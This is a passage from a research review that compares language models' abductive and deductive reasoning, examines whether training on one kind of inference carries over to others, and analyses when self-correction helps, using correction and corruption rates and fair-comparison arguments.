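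| Model | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples | Abduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 31.0% | 46.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4 | 72.2% | 41.7% | 95.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 37.5% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 53.2% | 37.0% | 84.7% | 75.5% |

Every model scored higher on deduction than on abduction, with or without solved examples in the prompt. But most of the abduction scores are so low that the models may have misunderstood the task. "Neither" is the correct answer to half the problems, so always giving that answer would score 50%, and only one of the eight abduction scores is higher. Without examples, GPT-4 never answered "neither" on the 108 abduction problems where it was correct, but it did on 48 of the 108 such deduction problems. Its abduction answers matched the deduction key 51.9% of the time and the abduction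 key 41.7% of the time, so it may often have been working out what followed from the premises.

The effect of the eight examples suggests the same conclusion, at least for Llama-3-70B. The examples doubled its abduction score and reduced its gap from 16 points to 9. Eight examples can't have taught it much about explanation, but they could have clarified what the question meant. GPT-4's abduction score fell with the same examples, for no obvious reason.

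The tasks are also imperfectly matched. When a premise contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 tended to pick the answer with "not" in it, doing so 68% of the time in abduction and 71% in deduction. That answer was correct for 17% of these abduction problems and 50% of these deduction problems, so the same tendency caused far more errors in abduction. GPT-4 also did worse on both tasks when the rule contradicted common sense instead of agreeing with it. Without examples, its accuracy fell from 47.0% to 34.9% in abduction and from 74.2% to 68.2% in deduction.

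Abe and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and limited each response to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Their results are good evidence that those models' immediate answers were worse in abduction, but weak evidence about what a current reasoning model can do.

### Missing rules and missing facts

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) compares induction with abduction in a world of invented creatures. The model reads some observations and an incomplete description of which creatures belong to which categories, and must supply the missing statement. If Amy, Jerry and Pamela are all dalpists and all rainy, the missing statement is "dalpists are rainy", which is induction. If dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown, and so is Jerry, the missing statement is "Jerry is a dalpist", which is abduction. In a third task, the model must infer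 that one category belongs to another, for example that all dalpists are rompuses. Sun and Saparov count this as both induction and abduction, but this report counts it as induction because the answer is a general rule.

The tests covered seven models, including GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, with 100 problems in each setting. A set of hypotheses was weakly correct if it explained every observation, and strongly correct only if it was also the simplest set. With a single missing statement and one level of categories, the models generally scored over 80% on all three tasks.

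With four levels, abduction was often the easiest. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a weak accuracy of nearly 50% when it had to say which category an individual belonged to, but only about 10% when it had to link two categories. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is about ten points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Sun and Saparov suggest that the model could solve the abduction problems by looking up a category with the right property, without following the links between categories. If so, the result depends more on how much of the description the model had to use than on the kind of inference.

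When several statements were missing, most models' accuracy fell from above 80% with one level of categories to below 50% with two, although the average number of missing statements rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The most common error was adding unnecessary hypotheses. For example, a model correctly proposed that every gomper is rainy, then added that every dropant is rainy, which already followed because dropants were a kind of gomper in the description.

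To measure this, Sun and Saparov counted how often each hypothesis was used in proving the observations. The quality of a set of hypotheses H, compared with the simplest set H*, is

q(H) = (average uses per hypothesis in H) / (average uses per hypothesis in H*),

or zero if H fails to explain the observations. Suppose that the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times, for an average of 3. A longer set has five hypotheses used ten times in all, for an average of 2. Its quality is 2/3. On 100 questions with three candidate answers each, this measure gave the highest score to the answer preferred by most of three human judges 79% of the time.

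GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama-3-70B, but they also often explained everything without finding the simplest explanation. Such explanations fail the third condition on abduction from the first section, that a hypothesis must be preferable to its rivals, and the models had trouble meeting this condition in induction as well. Sun and Saparov broke the errors down by number of levels, not by kind of inference, so it is unclear whether needless hypotheses are more common in induction or abduction.

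### Four tasks from the same stories

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found a wide gap between deduction and abduction. They wrote a program that generates stories in which people give, sell, lend, break and repair objects, with statements about family relations mixed in. The stories supply four kinds of question:

- Deduction: who has the ivory chess piece at the end?
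- Abduction: one event or starting fact is missing from the story; what is it?
- Induction: given examples of a family relation such as "great-aunt", which relation holds between two new people?
- Analogy: Agnes is to Andrea as Edward is to whom?

With three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on deduction, 74.3% on induction, 61.7% on analogy and 26.5% on abduction. Two other leading models in the test, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, also scored about 26% on abduction and over 80% on deduction. Abduction was the hardest kind of reasoning in this test, though it was often the easiest in the tasks about invented creatures.

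The deduction and abduction questions used the same stories but required different answers. An answer counted as correct only if its written steps also matched the reference solution. For deduction, the model had to give the object's state after each event. For abduction, it had to work backwards and give the state both before and after each event, which leaves more room for error. A gift and a sale also have the same effect on who owns and holds an object, so a model may infer that the chess piece changed hands but not whether it was given or sold. The marking program accepted equivalent descriptions of the missing event, so the score depends partly on what it counted as equivalent. The induction questions may have been easier because a model that had already learned what "great-aunt" means could deduce the answer without the examples.

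### Does abductive training carry over to new problems?

Zhu and colleagues designed the stories mainly to study training. They trained a small model with 107 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from scratch, so they knew all of its training data. They trained it first on short, simple stories and then with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training set had 140,000 deduction problems, 60,000 abduction problems, and 10,000 each of induction and analogy. They ran 15 versions of this training, varying the length and complexity of the stories.

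A problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 128 attempts. For deduction, induction and analogy, the gain on problems with lengths and complexities outside the training set was about 50–70% of the gain on those inside it. Abduction did not improve outside the training set. In ten versions of the training that allowed a detailed check, it got worse there in six and did not detectably change in the other four.

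Five of the six losses were smaller than five points. The sixth was 17.9 points, from a version that covered everything except the short, simple stories from the first stage of training. The model had apparently lost an ability it once had, which is different from failing to extend a new skill to harder problems. Averaging the two kinds of failure together may therefore understate how well abduction generalises. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

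Across all the study's training versions and story types, gains in deduction went with gains in abduction (a correlation of 0.40), and gains in induction went with gains in analogy. These pairs may reflect the subject of the questions more than the kind of reasoning. The deduction and abduction questions are about objects, while the induction and analogy questions are about families. Longer stories have more events involving the object, which makes the object questions harder and hardly affects the family questions. There is also a logical reason to expect deduction and abduction to improve together, since the model has to deduce what state the previous events led to in order to find a missing event. Deductive and abductive questions about families would help to separate these explanations. The correlations can't show that training on deduction improves abduction, because every version trained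 the model on all four kinds of inference in the same proportions.

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, got a much more encouraging result. They trained four existing models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on just 2,400 problems from seven datasets, and tested them on 11 other datasets. Their reward was

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

Coverage is the share of the observed details that the model's reasoning accounts for. Direction is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts by assuming the explanation, and 0.5 if it is mixed. Another language model judged both. All four models improved on all 11 datasets, by 7.4 points on average, and scored 2.7 points higher than models rewarded only for correct answers.

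It is less clear that the models improved at abduction in particular. Four of the 11 datasets were controls that tested other skills, such as predicting effects from causes or tracking where people think objects are. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 7.2 points on the controls and 8.7 on the seven abductive or related datasets, but the second figure falls to 5.5 without one dataset of murder mysteries. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 5.2 points on the controls and 8.5 on the other seven, or 4.8 without the murder mysteries.

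The murder mysteries also produced the largest gain, from 26.4% to 57.2%. Each mystery in the published dataset has two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. If Salimi and colleagues kept that format, the model's score rose from well below chance to slightly above it, and much of the gain may come from the model giving a usable answer more often.

Their best evidence that abductive data matters comes from a comparison with training on deduction and general reasoning problems, again with a reward only for correct answers. That training lowered the average score by 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.7 for the DeepSeek model, while the abductive data raised it by 5.9 and 3.8. However, the general training also lowered both models' scores on StrategyQA, a test of general reasoning, so it may just have been poor training.

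The abductive data included List Functions and another dataset in which the model writes a program to fit examples, both of which are induction in the sense used here. The model trained on this mixture of induction and abduction improved on both abductive and non-abductive tests, which is some evidence against a sharp division between the abilities.

### Training on one kind at a time

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, asked more directly whether one kind of inference helps another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on deduction, induction or abduction alone, using one artificial task for each, by having them imitate solutions written by larger "teacher" models. The deduction task was to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, the induction task was to continue a number sequence, and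 the abduction task was to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true.

Each kind of training had 16 variants, which differed in the model, the teacher and the training method. Deduction training improved induction in nine variants and abduction in nine. Abduction training improved deduction in four and induction in five. Induction training was in between. Cao and colleagues call deduction a "universal donor". On five datasets that were more realistic, the order was the same but the differences were small. The best average scores for Qwen3-8B were 70.1% after deduction training, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction. For Llama they were 58.7%, 57.6% and 56.8%.

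Abduction training did not give the best results on abduction tasks. On True Detective, a set of detective puzzles, the best Qwen3-8B model scored 44.5% after deduction training and 38.6% after abduction training. On ART, induction training gave better results than abduction training for both models. Cao and colleagues call this the "Abduction Paradox" and attribute it to abduction being inherently hard to learn.

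A simpler explanation is that the teachers made more mistakes in abduction. One teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, solved 33% of the deduction test problems, 55% of the induction problems and only 16% of the abduction problems. The other, Qwen3-30B, solved 82%, 81% and 74%. Cao and colleagues did not remove wrong solutions from the training data, so the models that learned abduction probably imitated the most errors. Another explanation is that the abduction task, finding truth values for abstract symbols, has little in common with explaining why someone left a shop frustrated, even if both count as abduction. It is arguably closer to the deduction task, since in both the model searches for truth values that make something true. With only one task for each kind of inference, it is hard to tell whether the kind of inference or the particular task made the difference.

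The best realistic averages came from imitating the Llama teacher, which got two-thirds of its deduction problems wrong. The students therefore seem unlikely to have learned mainly valid deduction from it. They may have learned something more general, such as the habit of working through conditions in order.

### Do size, data or reward explain the disagreement?

| | Zhu and colleagues | Salimi and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
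|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 107 million | 4–8 billion | 8 billion |
| Earlier training | Artificial stories only | General text | General text |
| Abductive training data | One task | Seven datasets | One task |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| New problems | Other story lengths and complexities | Other datasets | Other kinds of inference and other datasets |

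Reward is probably not the main reason for the difference between the studies. Zhu and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers, and abduction still failed to generalise. Salimi and colleagues' models gained about 4.7 points on average even when rewarded only for correct answers. Reward still mattered within each study. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded answers alone, abduction fell below its level before reinforcement learning, and giving the steps even a 20% weight fixed this.

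Model size is harder to rule out. Zhu and colleagues repeated one version of their training with models of 51 million to 1.02 billion parameters. In the larger models, abduction scores rose from 20.7% to 33.5% and deduction scores from 46.6% to 65.5%, but abduction remained the weakest kind of reasoning. The researchers tested generalisation beyond the training range only at 107 million parameters. The larger models in the other two studies had also been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, including many explanations, before the experiments began. A few thousand problems might bring out an ability that such a model already has but be too few to create one.

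The range of the training data is a more promising explanation. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 8.2 points when Salimi and colleagues trained it on both generating and selecting hypotheses, but only 5.4 when they trained it on generating alone and 4.5 on selecting alone. Cao and colleagues trained models that were as large on a single abductive task, and the training carried over poorly. The training method may also have contributed. When Salimi and colleagues trained two models to imitate written solutions to their abductive problems, instead of using reinforcement learning, the average scores fell slightly. Abductive training could therefore fail to carry over because the practice was too narrow or because the model only copied solutions, even if abduction is not a separate ability.

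## What happens when a model revises its answer, and how is the effect measured?

A round of refinement starts from an answer the model has already given. The model receives feedback, which it may have written itself, and produces a new answer. Some rule then determines which answer to keep and whether to run another round.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes examples of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correcting a wrong answer and spoiling a right one after being told to review its work and find problems. In the first, Christina has invited 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absences twice and answered 9 bags and $18. Its review was muddled but led to the correct answer of 12 bags and $24. In the second, GPT-3.5 correctly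 calculated that Terry would spend $75 on yogurt in 30 days, but its review reported a mistake and its revised answer was wrong.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback and refinement. The rule for accepting a revision can matter just as much as these stages. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, check its answers to the 1,319 school maths problems in GSM8K. The acceptance rule kept the first answer in 1,301 cases, 432 of them by default. The model had 533 problems right both before and after the round, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

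### Four ways to get a second answer

| Procedure | What the model has for its second attempt |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic self-correction | The question and its own earlier output |
| External feedback | The same, plus outside information about the answer, such as a failed test |
| Fresh sampling | Only the question, as if for the first time |
| New evidence | A changed question, with facts that were missing before |

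In fresh sampling, the model answers the question again without access to its earlier answer. This is not refinement, but it shows how much a second attempt helps without revision. Its most common form is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and selects the most frequent one.

New evidence differs from feedback in that the first answer may not have contained a mistake, as in the example of Tim and Harry jogging. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that formal theories of belief revision deal with such cases, where new information conflicts with an existing belief. A prompt that only asks a model to reconsider gives it no new information.

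Outside information can also make revisions worse. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it had only the task and the program, and 100 when it also had material written by another model.

### What makes a test fair

In several early studies, researchers checked each answer against the answer key, stopped if it was right, and had the model try again if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this check, on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

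| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Using the answer key keeps every correct answer and gives the model more attempts at the others, which is a large advantage on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options would fix a quarter of the errors in one round and half in two rounds. Two rounds would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, compared with the 89.7% that the model itself reached.

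A fair test also has to compare revision with an alternative that uses the same amount of computation. Each round in this experiment took two more calls to the model, one for the review and one for the new answer, so two rounds took five calls including the first answer. Five calls could instead produce five independent answers. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a majority vote scored 88.2%.

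Voting does not always outperform revision. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), a single answer scored 58.4%, a vote among five scored 67.5%, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, scored 70.3% with an average of 3.8 calls. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because some responses are much longer than others. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples may reduce random error but leave a shared systematic error unchanged. If most of the samples misread the question in the same way, the majority will be wrong.

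A fair test of self-correction needs a first prompt that states the task as clearly as the correction prompt does. In one writing task, the model had to use 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them. GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, initial coverage was 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

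*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes Huang and colleagues' general conclusion. It reports that intrinsic self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token, is zero. But Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature, with a prompt saying the answer could be correct or incorrect. Its GSM8K score still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round, and was 90.0% after two. These models are three years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the objections about answer keys, computation and prompts apply to any test of refinement.

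### Correction and corruption

The change in accuracy after a round of revision combines two opposite effects. The correction rate, w, is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right, and the corruption rate, c, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

Let a(t) be the accuracy after t rounds. Of the answers that are right, a share 1 − c stay right. Of the remaining 1 − a(t), a share w become right. Adding the two groups gives

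a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − c) + (1 − a(t))w.

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, which means (1 − a)w = ac. Solving for a gives the limit

a* = w / (w + c).

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy gets there:

a(t+1) − a* = (1 − w − c)(a(t) − a*).

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − w − c. If w is 0.3 and c is 0.1, for example, the limit is 75% and each round covers 40% of the remaining distance. A model that starts at 50% improves toward 75%, and one that starts at 90% declines toward it.

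A round therefore helps only if accuracy is below the limit, that is, if w/c is greater than a/(1 − a). In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng propose this as a rule for deciding whether to continue. The requirement gets much stricter as models improve. Reitich calculates that at 75% accuracy the correction rate must be more than three times the corruption rate, and at 95% more than 19 times.

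To measure how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, researchers need to record what happened to each answer, because accuracy before and after a round shows only the net change. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17.

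Zhang compared the answers of 29 open models before and after one round of revision on three tests, though not every model took every test. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest gains, 25.5 points on GSM8K, but it also changed 44 of its 230 correct answers to wrong ones. Its initial score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for school arithmetic, so some of the gain may have come from completing or reformatting answers rather than from better reasoning.

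### Are the rates constant?

The limit predicts later rounds only if w and c stay the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make that assumption in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and derive the same law. They write it using the "confidence level" (1 − c) and "critique score" (w) from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They estimated both from one round and compared the predicted curve with five rounds of actual self-correction.

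The curves match closely in Yang and colleagues' plots, but the paper gives no figures for the size of the error. The tests used eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. Yang and colleagues also set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, and it converged to the same final accuracy each time, as the formula predicts. With the prompt "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a lower limit. They also simulated a perfect checker that keeps every correct answer unchanged. This makes c zero, so accuracy approaches 100% for any w above zero, even if the model is poor at correcting wrong answers.

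Yang and colleagues report the round-by-round rates only for Llama3-8B, where they were nearly constant. Their procedure also makes this result more likely, because in each round the model gets its latest answer but not the earlier history.

The correction rate w, the share of wrong answers that a round fixes, could easily fall over successive rounds because the easiest errors disappear first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. Forty are slips, and each round fixes half of those that remain. The other 60 are misunderstandings that it never fixes. The first round corrects 20 of 100 errors, the second 10 of 80 and the third 5 of 70, so w falls from 0.20 to 0.125 to about 0.07. If no right answers become wrong, a formula that keeps w at its first-round value of 0.20 predicts that all 100 answers will eventually be right, even though the 60 misunderstandings will remain.

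In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) selected harder GSM8K problems that three older models had got wrong and let each model try to correct its errors, once in one test and up to three times in another. The results allow a rough check of whether the correction rate is constant. If each round corrected the same share w of the remaining wrong answers, and corrected answers stayed correct, the total share corrected after three rounds would be 1 − (1 − w)³.

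| Model | Corrected in one round | Predicted after three | Measured after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.8% | 61% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29.1% | 64% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 16.7% | 42% | 20.0% |

The prediction is fairly accurate for the two weaker models but much too high for DeepSeek, which stopped improving after the first round. According to Li, this is because DeepSeek's errors were mostly in understanding the problem or in logic, while GPT-3.5's were mostly in calculation. This explanation is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, DeepSeek made only 30 of them, and the one-round and three-round tests used different procedures. Li gave the models only wrong answers to revise, so the study can't measure how many right answers they would have changed to wrong ones.

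### Which tasks benefit from a second look?

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested one round of intrinsic self-correction on tasks where they expected it to help. In SAT, the model has to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that every clause is satisfied. Such an assignment is hard to find but simple to check. The models also answered difficult reasoning questions from BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), some multiple-choice and some with open answers, and expert-level questions from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam). They also played three word games: Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

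For SAT and the games, the model answered, then checked and revised its answer in a single step. For BBEH and HLE, it first wrote a critique, then a revised answer. The temperature was zero throughout. The samples were 234 SAT problems, about 500 open and 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions, 200 multiple-choice HLE questions, and 200 to 400 rounds of each game.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open | BBEH, multiple-choice | HLE |
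|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 17.0 → 25.7% | 27.8 → 26.5% | 9.5 → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 28.8 → 31.9% | 35.0 → 34.5% | 11.0 → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 35.3 → 47.0% | 39.0 → 42.8% | 13.5 → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 38.2 → 43.4% | 42.0 → 47.8% | 16.5 → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 80.9 → 82.3% | 84.0 → 85.1% | 34.2 → 35.4% |

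Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study, so Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman, and "Gemini Pro" refers to both models. Every model improved significantly on SAT and on the open BBEH questions, but only DeepSeek and Flash Lite did so on the multiple-choice questions. Five of the 15 results in the word games were significant improvements. In Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue 98.7% of the time and did worse after revision.

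The SAT gains are large, but the study doesn't show that self-correction is the best use of the extra computation, because it didn't test sampling fresh answers instead. The first SAT prompt also asked for values that satisfy all the clauses, while the second told the model to check the clauses one by one. Putting that instruction in the first prompt might have produced some of the improvement.

Stav and colleagues compared the gains from revision across BBEH's 23 kinds of task. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each task for how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning intensity, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05). The correlation with verifiability was significant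 for only three of the five models when each was considered individually.

Zebra puzzles, which require working out who owns what from a set of clues, gained the most, at 16.2 points. Film recommendations lost the most, at 4.3 points, and had the lowest score for reasoning and one of the lowest for verifiability. This fits the idea that revision helps when a model can check its work. But many of the tasks near the top are deductive puzzles, while those near the bottom include judging sarcasm and recommending films, so the correlation doesn't show whether the quality of the check or the kind of reasoning explains the difference.

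### Two cases worked through

Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction, so it is possible to calculate the two rates.

Mistral solved 81 of the 234 SAT problems at first. Revision corrected 76 of the 153 wrong answers and made 5 of the 81 right ones wrong, so w = 76/153 ≈ 0.50 and c = 5/81 ≈ 0.06. Accuracy therefore rose from 35% to 65%. If the rates stayed constant, accuracy would rise to 78% and then 84% in the next two rounds, and approach a limit of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06), or about 89%.

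Claude Haiku initially answered 140 of the 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions correctly. Revision corrected 51 of the 260 wrong answers and made 53 of the 140 right ones wrong, so w ≈ 0.20 and c ≈ 0.38. These changes nearly cancelled out, and accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%. At these rates the limit is about 34%, so more rounds would keep changing answers without improving the score.

Both limits are extrapolations, because Stav and colleagues measured only one round. Mistral's unsolved formulas are probably harder than those it fixed, so its correction rate may fall in later rounds. The corruption rate, c, is also uncertain because it is estimated from five spoiled answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14%, which alone would put the limit anywhere between 78% and 96%.

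Claude Haiku answered 22 of 200 HLE questions correctly before revision and 27 after, but it got only five questions right both times. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, it would get about three right both times by chance. The small improvement looks more like the result of guessing again than of correcting the first answers.

### Reconsidering or answering again?

Tao and colleagues tested this possibility. Five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered each question and then either revised their answer or answered again without seeing it. The researchers ran both versions ten times. They also had people revise their own answers under the same instructions.

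The main test was MalAlgoQA, which has 709 questions. In each one, the model reads a maths problem and a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and picks which of four lines of reasoning would lead to that answer. The task is abductive because the model has to explain how someone reached the answer. However, the model chooses from a fixed list of explanations, and a careful reader can check most of them by following the calculation.

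For four of the five models, the difference between revising and answering again was within the margin of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising, at 80.9% against 82.9%. People improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points between their first and second answers. On TISER, a test of reasoning about time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained significantly from revision, scoring 54.8% against 53.0%, although Tao and colleagues report no such gain.

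In a further experiment, the researchers told each model whether its first MalAlgoQA answer was right. The models then kept at least 97% of their right answers, but the feedback didn't always help them correct the wrong ones. Choosing at random among the other three options would correct a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%, but Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large corrected only 17%.

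Tao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 through up to five passes on MalAlgoQA. They measured the gain from each pass as

ΔI = log₂ p(new) − log₂ p(old),

where p is the share of ten runs that give the correct answer. Going from five correct runs to ten would be a gain of one bit. When a model kept revising its own answer, the gain was close to zero from the start. Starting from two independent answers, or from another model's answer, sometimes helped in the first revision, but the gain from later passes was again close to zero. This measure is accuracy on a different scale, as the researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't add independent evidence. A gain of zero can also mean that corrections and corruptions are in balance, as with Claude Haiku on BBEH, and DeepSeek-R1 started at about 95%, which left little room for improvement.

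Their explanation is that a model's earlier answer contains no information about the right answer beyond what the model could get from the question. But a lack of information can't be the whole problem, because the formula in SAT already determines which values work, and Mistral still went from 35% to 65% by doing more work on the same information. The explanation fits better when the question leaves the answer open. Tao and colleagues also had models guess the rating, from 1 to 10, that a reviewer had given a film. The text of a review doesn't determine the exact number, and all five models guessed less accurately when they revised than when they answered again.

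The MalAlgoQA results are harder to explain in this way, because the calculations usually determine the answer. The prompt format may partly explain them. It called for a choice and one or two sentences of explanation, which left the models little space to check anything, except for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The SAT prompt, by contrast, included an instruction to check every clause.

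## Does repeated refinement help with deduction?

To revise a faulty deduction, a reasoner has to find the invalid step, repair it if possible, and redo whatever depends on it. Suppose the facts are that Dave is big and that Dave is young, and the rules are:

- Rule 1: Blue people are kind.
- Rule 2: Kind people are young.
- Rule 3: Big, young people are quiet.
- Rule 4: Kind, quiet people are popular.

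Asked whether Dave is popular, a model answers True and writes:

1. Dave is young, so he is kind (rule 2).
2. Dave is big and young, so he is quiet (rule 3).
3. Dave is kind and quiet, so he is popular (rule 4).

Step 1 is invalid because rule 2 implies that kind people are young, not that young people are kind. Step 2 doesn't use step 1, so it remains valid. Step 3 applies rule 4 correctly, but to a premise the model hasn't established. Nothing else implies that Dave is kind, so the reviser has to delete step 1, keep step 2, withdraw step 3 and change the answer to Unknown. If Dave were also blue, rule 1 would support the conclusion of step 1, and the answer would stay True.

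*FaithSieve* (2026) uses two scores for finding errors in mathematical proofs. Binary accuracy measures whether a system can tell valid proofs from invalid ones, while exact accuracy also requires it to identify the first erroneous step. A model that identified step 3 as the source of the mistake about Dave would get credit for binary accuracy but not exact accuracy, and it would probably repair the wrong step.

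### Finding the error unaided

In 2023, models were not very good at recognising invalid steps. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked models whether each of 4,640 single reasoning steps was correct. Half were correct, and the rest covered 232 kinds of fallacy. Most models scored between 60% and 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually did worse on formal fallacies, such as the one about Dave, than on informal ones, which go wrong in their content. GPT-3.5 scored 74.1% on formal fallacies and 87.9% on informal ones. GPT-4 did about equally well on both and scored 87.7% overall. If its errors on different steps were independent, it would judge every step of a ten-step derivation correctly only 27% of the time.

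A test of whether a model can detect fallacies needs correct steps as well as fallacious ones. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) points out that a benchmark without valid arguments can't measure over-flagging, which means calling sound reasoning fallacious. During refinement, over-flagging leads a model to replace right answers.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising them. GPT-4 proposed an answer, criticised it in a separate prompt and tried again, stopping when it accepted its own answer or after 15 rounds. The tasks were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match) and Blocksworld (planning moves to rearrange blocks).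 Each test had 100 problems. The researchers also tried replacing GPT-4's criticism with a sound checker, a program that never accepts an answer that breaks the rules.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% |
| Revision, GPT-4 as critic | 3% | 2% | 55% |
| Revision, sound checker gives only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% |
| Revision, sound checker gives the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% |
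| 15 fresh answers, sound checker picks | 28% | 40% | 68% |

When tested separately as a checker, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains from a sound checker came largely from having many guesses and a reliable way to pick a right one. That explanation fits graph colouring, where fresh answers did as well as revised ones, better than it fits Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told which move failed first but only 60% when told only that the plan was wrong. Each move in a plan depends on the earlier ones, as steps in a derivation often do, so knowing where the first error occurred is probably more useful in planning than in graph colouring.

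Later models did much better without outside help. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested models from October 2024. With up to ten rounds of self-critique, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when each plan was judged by a vote across five critiques, close to the 91.5% it achieved with an exact checker.

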